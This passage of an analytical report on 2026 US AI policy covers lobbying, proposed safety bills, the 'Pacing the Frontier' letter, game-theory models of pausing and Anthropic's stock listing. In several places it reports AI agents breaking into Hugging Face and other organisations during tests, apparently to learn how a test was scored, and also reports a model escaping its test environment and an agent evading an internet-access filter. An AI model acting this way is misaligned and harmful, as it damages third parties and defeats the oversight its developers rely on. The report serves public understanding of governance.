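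After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. Their objections may not have been his only reason, since public opinion was also shifting. The donations were his own money, but he needed the employees who objected, as Google's managers had in 2018.

### Why a few donors can pay when the public does not

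Olson's theory of small groups explains how such campaigns get funded. A hypothetical venture capital firm's AI holdings would gain $2 billion if Congress overrode state laws. If $50 million of election spending raised the chance of that by five percentage points, it would return $100 million on average, and the firm would profit even if no other investor contributed. If the same law cost each of 200 million adults $20, their total loss would be $4 billion, twice the firm's gain. But a five-point change in the law's chances would be worth only $1 to each adult, and no single adult could bring about that change by spending $1.

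Members of the public can act on AI policy by considering candidates' positions on it when they vote, which requires little more of people who are voting anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, so this result does not by itself show that voters want safety testing.

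Olson's theory predicts which interests will organise, but not that they will want the same thing. Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic both profit from AI and can afford a campaign. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups that dislike state rules, while Anthropic was founded by people who worry about catastrophe and already does much of the testing that a safety law would require.

Two rich groups on opposite sides can also waste a lot of money. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such rivalries as contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If victory is worth $200 million to each side, each does best to spend $50 million. Each then has an even chance of winning, the same as if both had spent $1. Both would gain by agreeing to spend less, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

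Anthropic's $40 million is weak evidence of conviction, because it is about 0.002 per cent of the company's stock market value in November. The political risk may have been a greater sacrifice, because Anthropic was funding opposition to the president's preferred policy in the same year that his administration had barred it from Pentagon work.

### What seventeen experts said about industry influence

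For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how the industry affects American policy. They defined regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and successful lobbying for good ones.

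| Channel | Interviewees who named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others, and set default standards |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence which research and researchers get attention |
| Information management | 9 | Companies know more than officials and choose what to release |

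The interviewees worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Stigler's classic concern, by contrast, was that established companies would obtain strict rules to keep out new ones. Wei and colleagues also say capture could lead to federal policies that override better state ones, which is what critics fear from the bills now before Congress.

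Interviews like these can reveal how influence works, because people close to policy notice things that lobbying registers omit. They can't show how much each channel matters. If 15 people mention agenda-setting, it is a familiar channel, but it may not have changed more laws than donations have. The study had only 17 interviewees, and the numbers who mentioned academic capture and information management differ by one. Because the interviewees came from outside the companies, they could describe what companies did more reliably than why. They also spoke before Leading the Future existed, so experts asked today might emphasize election spending more, which was not among the four channels named most often.

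Wei and colleagues point out that some accusations of regulatory capture are a form of lobbying. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused people who warn of catastrophe of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Investors who oppose safety laws have made similar accusations. These accusations may be right about a particular clause, but the people making them would often profit from its removal.

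### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In March 2025 Axios (2025) observed that leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to describing the policies they needed to grow and to beat China. OpenAI changed course again on 9 September 2026. Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. He wanted:

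- common testing and independent assessment of the most capable models
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents
- a duty to monitor models for behaviour that breaks the limits people have set
- prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model breaks into and materially affects

The last request would have covered what OpenAI's own models did to Hugging Face in July, so it is reasonable evidence that the company had really changed its view, although by September it could expect legislators to impose such a duty anyway.

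It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted anyone to be able to stop it from releasing a model. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory evaluation "gates" before deployment among the company's requests, but Lehane's text mentions such a gate only as something OpenAI had introduced for its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Lehane did ask governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. However, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that outside evaluators could not block a release under the federal plan OpenAI had published in June. A company can accept many tests fairly easily if no result can delay its product.

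NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that critics close to the White House argued the AI companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's text gives this argument little support. As in California, OpenAI wanted small developers exempted, and Lehane asked Congress not to use safety rules to restrict open models, which are often the cheapest alternative to OpenAI's own. A more plausible commercial motive is gaining trust. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and Lehane wrote that people and institutions would not adopt AI they didn't trust.

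Brockman's donations make OpenAI's position harder to interpret. Lehane listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported, yet Brockman, the company's president, had helped to fund the group that spent $8 million against the law's author. Brockman gave as an individual, and executives can disagree with their company's policy. Still, a legislator deciding how seriously to take the September call might reasonably consider both his donations and the company's stated position.

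### What Anthropic's draft bill would do

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said the bill followed the "Advanced AI Framework" the company had published in June.

That framework covers only the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it applies to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion.

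Under the draft, these developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. They would also have to let outside evaluators review them regularly. Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

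Blocking a model would be much harder. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

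The word "imminent" matters a great deal here. If testers found that a model created a 2% chance of a pathogen release within two years, and the release would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 200 deaths, four times the bill's threshold. A judge could still reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent and let the company continue.

Through federal pre-emption, the bill would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force, but states could no longer suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. This restriction would apply to state courts as well as legislatures, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

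### Safety or self-protection?

One reason to think Anthropic was trying to improve public safety is that its draft would make testing and outside evaluation compulsory across the country, including in states that require neither. No federal law does this now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. He also thought it better in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. For example, Anthropic's draft has stronger rules on evaluators' access to information.

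Someone who cares about safety could also want to limit the president's power to halt a model. The administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An official who can stop a dangerous model on his own authority can also use that power to punish a company for criticising the government. Bullock accepted that this risk might justify weaker emergency powers.

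Critics thought the draft mainly protected Anthropic. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. He also objected to the timing, because Anthropic was offering to override state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress, even though political support for stricter rules had grown since the summer. A stronger bipartisan bill already existed, although a weak one might have been easier to pass.

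The clauses differ in how well they fit each explanation.

| Clause | If Anthropic mainly wants safety | If it mainly wants to protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and public reports | Expected | Cheap to accept, since it already does much of this |
| No licences or official standards for evaluators | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Only a federal court can block a model | Expected if it distrusts the president | Expected |
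| Commerce cannot update the standards | Partly explained by the same distrust | Expected |
| States cannot suspend a model | Hard to explain | Expected |

If the clause on evaluators lets anyone register as one and lets developers choose whom to hire, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding reviews. Anthropic may trust itself to choose a strict evaluator, but it has no reason to trust every competitor to do so.

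Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving it in use. This omission may matter less than he suggests, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe.

The ban on state action is the strongest evidence for the critics. Fear of a vindictive president explains why Anthropic would want a judge to approve federal orders, but it doesn't explain the ban, because California's courts do not answer to the president. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a company can't operate if any of fifty states may switch off its product, but that is mainly a business concern.

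The clause is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's record. In 2025 the company lobbied against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. Amodei called that ban "far too blunt an instrument", partly because Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Bores, who had by then lost his primary, argued that the October draft did not meet this condition because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

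*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The problem may therefore be partly due to careless drafting. A revised text that left state courts free to act would support that explanation.

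A separate report fits the view that Anthropic fears federal officials more than disclosure. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays an account from Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed a bipartisan Senate bill. The company wanted developers to disclose their models' risks publicly, but it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against them. The account rests on unnamed sources. If the account is right, neither a pure concern for safety nor a simple wish to avoid regulation would predict Anthropic's position.

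### The White House and the next Congress

The White House has mostly opposed new regulation, especially by states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump later dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", and he still encourages the industry to police itself.

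His administration has nevertheless used existing powers to restrict AI companies. In June, a Commerce Department export control took Anthropic's models offline. The Institute for Law & AI argued that this amounted to an improvised licensing system and made a federal statute urgent. So even a company with no interest in safety might want regulation, because the alternative is unpredictable intervention.

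The November election changed what Congress was likely to accept. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws so that the federal rules would be a minimum standard. The original clause would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under the new version, a state could still require an audit every year if the federal law required one every two years. This change would defeat Leading the Future's main aim of a single set of rules for the whole country.

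Democrats still can't pass such a law alone. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for delaying a bill indefinitely. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto with every member voting would take 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats hold. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and it needs the support of only 41 senators to block a bill in the Senate.

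## The 2026 appeal for a way to slow AI development

For more than two years, Anthropic promised to stop on its own if it had to, without waiting for rules that applied to all its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

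Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

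Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Arithmetic partly supports this claim. If three developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a pause by one cuts the total risk only from about 3 per cent to about 2 per cent. The benefit could be smaller if its customers then move to a less careful rival.

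Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raises an alarm. The condition about a lead is also weak because only one company can be well ahead of all the others. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would ever pause, and in a close race none would. But the old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic relax its main commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Rivals could therefore never fully rely on it to stop.

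### A request for tools

Five months later, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help with the problem Kaplan had described. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 of them had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. The signatories wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand and control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

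Amodei, Kaplan and several other Anthropic founders signed the appeal. Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Willison later counted 1,324 names.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees of the two companies who signed the letter were therefore agreeing with their employers, unlike the staff who protested over Project Maven.

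The letter followed soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a security test. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

The attack may have persuaded some people to sign, but the letter does not mention it, and Anthropic's endorsement cited the company's own research on AI that improves itself. A record of who had signed before the attack became public would help show how much the attack mattered.

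### Why the wording attracted so many people

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz identified several choices that widened support. The organisers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote of "pacing" AI and avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown". They also left out any detailed account of how AI might kill people, so nobody had to accept one to sign. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, signed although he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. He thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

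Suppose an employee sees a one in five chance that AI will become dangerous enough to require a slowdown. A slowdown would have a benefit of 100 if the danger is real and none if it isn't, and would do 30 in harm either way. Slowing down now has an expected value of 20 − 30, or −10, so she opposes it. Preparing the tools for a slowdown does 1 in harm, and governments would use them only if the danger appeared. Preparing them has an expected value of 0.2 × (100 − 30) − 1, or 13, so she signs the appeal. A colleague who thinks the danger is certain would also sign, because he needs the same tools.

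Her calculation assumes that people will recognise the danger in time to act. If they recognise it too late, the tools are worth much less, and the case for slowing down earlier is stronger.

Because the letter suited people with such different views, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer would accept next. Signing also took little courage at the companies that had endorsed the letter. Even so, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 267 anonymous signatures among the 1,134 at launch, almost a quarter. Some of these signers may have feared their managers and others may have wanted to avoid attention, but none of them could expect public credit.

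Mowshowitz also relays an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind had signed by the evening of the launch. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, so its higher figure could reflect conviction, friendship or a wish to please the boss. The LinkedIn numbers also include sales staff and lawyers, so a company that employs more of them will have a lower percentage even if its researchers are just as worried.

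### When a company should pause

The letter's signatories believed that companies would race even if they all preferred a slower pace. A game in which two firms each choose whether to pause or continue shows when that is true. The first number in each cell is the payoff to firm A.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Firm A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

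In this assurance game, if p is the chance that B pauses, A can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from continuing. Pausing is better for A when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the firm that continues could take most of the market, continuing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Pausing would be better only if p exceeded 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. The firms are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer pausing together to continuing together. A promise to pause is not credible in this game, even if the people making it are sincere.

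Several measures could still get the firms to pause.

| Measure, when continuing alone would pay 5 | Effect on payoffs | Chance needed that the other pauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pausing never pays |
| Staff threaten to resign if their firm races alone | 5 falls to 3.5 | Above 80% |
| Inspectors expose cheating within a month | 5 falls to 2.25, and 0 rises to 1.83 | Above 9% |
| Government fines any firm that continues by 2.5 | 5 falls to 2.5, and 2 falls to −0.5 | Any |

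The figures for inspection assume that the pause lasts a year and that the honest firm restarts as soon as it learns of the cheating. The cheat gets 5 for one month and 2 for the other eleven, an average of 2.25. The honest firm gets 0 for one month and 2 for eleven, an average of about 1.83. Cheating is no longer the better choice if the other firm is likely to pause. But inspection has this effect only if a firm can't gain a decisive lead in a month. If AI systems can rapidly improve their successors, a month may be long enough, which is a reason to set up inspections before AI systems reach that point.

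Public signatures mainly affect beliefs. When Amodei signs, competitors learn something about what Anthropic would do, because he runs the company. They learn less about that from the signatures of a few hundred engineers, but may infer that managers would face trouble for racing ahead. Signatures can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game only if they also change the payoffs, for example because the signatories might resign.

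The real situation involves more than two firms. If three rivals must all pause and each decides independently, a firm that needs a two-thirds chance of success must be more than 87 per cent confident that each will pause. Chinese developers are also potential rivals, and none of the companies whose staff signed is Chinese. Fortune (2026) noted a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and that some experts propose an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides.

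Such an agreement could also be more predictable than the Trump administration's improvised interventions, which by July had taken an Anthropic model offline and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model.

### Amodei's three steps

On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. The next day Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier.

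Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

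He thought that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 an extra year or two could be valuable. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its stated safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
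- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second could break competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products, and the third depends on governments. The order of the steps also makes sense in the game between two firms, because evaluators can provide the verification a joint slowdown would need.

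Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession, because models can be dangerous before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

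Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company that can hold back its own unsafe models may not need an agreement. But it doesn't address what happens when a rival gains customers by releasing an unsafe model.

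Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to object. If everyone slows down together, the companies in front tend to stay there. Alberto thought that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated progress at the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A joint slowdown could therefore suit those two companies better than Meta. But Musk backed Amodei even though his own company was also behind, so a firm's position in the race does not fully predict what its leader says.

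Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the governance of AI. Amodei's plan gave some grounds for suspicion, since it combined cooperation on safety with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

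### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their work before Amodei's essay. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

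OpenAI went further in September, pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's later claim that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is probably true, but OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had attacked another business and probed government websites, and a worse incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws. An accident would have made continuing less profitable for OpenAI whatever its rivals did. These pauses are better evidence that OpenAI took the danger to itself seriously than that it would slow down for the common good.

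The companies' record on evaluators is mixed. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

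Those terms are much stronger than those of an ordinary audit, but Anthropic seems not to have offered them readily. CNA also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a lot of control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to that report, Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, can examine only specified questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

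Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so those that want to be chosen again have a reason to soften their criticism.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that OpenAI had picked credible organisations but fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits the company to much less than Altman promised, so OpenAI may have been measuring itself against the easier commitment. Mowshowitz hoped the agreements would be a first step.

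### The essays of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, though it could still use the model for safety work during that time.

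These principles were much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated six weeks earlier. Under that draft, only a federal judge could block a model, and states could not act. Amodei now wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the rules. A company that cared only about protecting itself would have had little reason to propose either. But the concession on states gave up less than it would have before the November election, which had made a federal ban on state safety laws less likely.

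Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that this wait could grow.

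OpenAI published its own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI could surpass people and thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity. OpenAI also said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is the uncertainty about p in the game, and publishing perplexity figures can reduce it slightly. Two days before the essay, Mowshowitz had noted that OpenAI had already released data on its models' perplexity over time.

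The table compares these statements with what each company had done by early December.

| Company | Statement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators should have employee-like access | Gave it to six people from METR, and less to other evaluators |
| Anthropic | Companies should wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Waits 14 days |
| OpenAI | Will match Anthropic on evaluators | Agreed narrower access with four assessors |
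| OpenAI | Open to slowing down alongside others | Paused alone after its own incidents |
| Meta | No industry-wide slowdown needed | Delayed a model over safety and security |

Critics in Congress thought slowing down was not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes one of them, Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, AI has great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely.

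### Does conditional support cost anything?

A company that promises to slow down only if everyone else does may never have to keep its promise. If a joint slowdown would cost it $20 billion, and it sees a 2 per cent chance that all its rivals and the American and Chinese governments will agree, the promise has an expected cost of $400 million, or less if the company could back out later. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, better relations with recruits, customers and legislators could easily be worth that much. Trump's rejection of a slowdown made agreement less likely, which further lowered the expected cost of repeating the promise. For this reason, some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock listing.

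This criticism is right that conditional promises are weak evidence of sincerity, but they are not evidence of insincerity either. Like the two developers deciding whether to test, a firm can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone. Anthropic's decision in February is therefore consistent with its later support for a joint slowdown.

Amodei refuses to support a complete pause, but he has not said whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, as Mowshowitz asked him to in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If he would oppose one even then, fear of rivals does not explain his opposition, and his preferences differ from those of the firms in the game. His other reasons suggest that he might.

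Restraint is better evidence when no one else has promised to match it. Anthropic announced its training delay although Meta had not joined, Trump had refused and no incident had forced it to act. If a company's models double in capability every four months, a six-week delay leaves it with models about a fifth less capable than they would have been. That is a noticeable handicap, though UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei also called the measures experiments, so the company can end them at any time.

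Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose. A company that feared falling behind would accept a short delay alone and ask for a longer one that binds everybody, but so would a company that wanted credit for restraint while delaying as little as possible. The second explanation would become less plausible if Anthropic lengthened its own wait before any law required it to.

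Amodei gave a reason why restraint may hurt a firm less than it seems. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a firm that pauses alone gains some recruits, which might raise its payoff from 0 to 1. In the game where continuing alone has a payoff of 3, pausing would then be worthwhile if the other firm were more than 50% likely to pause too. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise such practices mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about what attracts researchers.

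A larger recruitment benefit would also make the delay weaker evidence of conviction, because Anthropic would be giving up less. Outsiders can't easily judge how much it gave up, because they don't know whether the company had enough computing power to start in November or whether the model was ready to train. METR's staff may be able to find out from inside the company, and Anthropic has agreed not to veto what they publish about its practices.

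## Pay, shares and charitable pledges at Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq eleven days before the company announced its training delay. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock listing on record. Its prospectus, the document it published for investors before listing, shows how much money its staff have tied to the share price. Those staff include nearly every insider who could warn a regulator about the company.

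### How much the staff hold

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of equity, and each of its seven founders more than $20 billion. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, which are worth about $141 billion in total, the other employees hold $91 billion, or about $17 million each on average. If it excludes them, the average is about $44 million.

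The higher average is the right one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) traces the $232 billion to two items in the prospectus: 1.77 billion stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has met certain conditions. The founders' wealth is instead mostly in shares they already own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 to 245 million shares for each founder, including some options, so their holdings may overlap slightly with the $232 billion. Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) also says the $44 million average leaves the founders out.

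Employees could not have collected the full average of $44 million each on listing day. Exercising each option costs $2.91 on average, which reduces that figure by about $1 million. More importantly, much of the equity had not vested. According to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. The stock units had not met their service condition by listing day. At $83 a share, those proportions give an average of about $16 million in vested options and $26 million in unvested awards per employee.

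An employee whom Anthropic dismissed would normally lose only her unvested shares. If she holds the average amount of these and sees a 1 in 100 chance of being dismissed for public criticism, her expected loss is about $260,000, which is part of c in the participation rule.

The prospectus does not show how much each person holds, but Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million. If Hill's model is right, the median employee has just over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

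Joining early mattered more than seniority for the value of an employee's shares. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, but more than four-fifths of the workforce joined after 2024. In May 2024 the company advertised an administrative job that mostly involved managing calendars and expenses. The salary was $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and equity was "a major component" of the pay. A $10 million shareholding equals about 60 years of that salary.

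### What a delayed release would cost

Suppose safety testers persuade Anthropic to delay a model for two months, and its shares fall by 2 per cent.

| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Loss from a 2% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Middle employee, on Hill's estimates | About $10 million | $200,000 |
| Average employee | $44 million | $880,000 |
| Employee with $100 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Founder | $20 billion | $400 million |

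Ordinary market movements are much larger. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which reduced the average holding by more than $7 million. Someone who can accept that loss may not worry much about another 2 per cent, although she may be able to influence whether the model comes out on time, and she can't influence the market.

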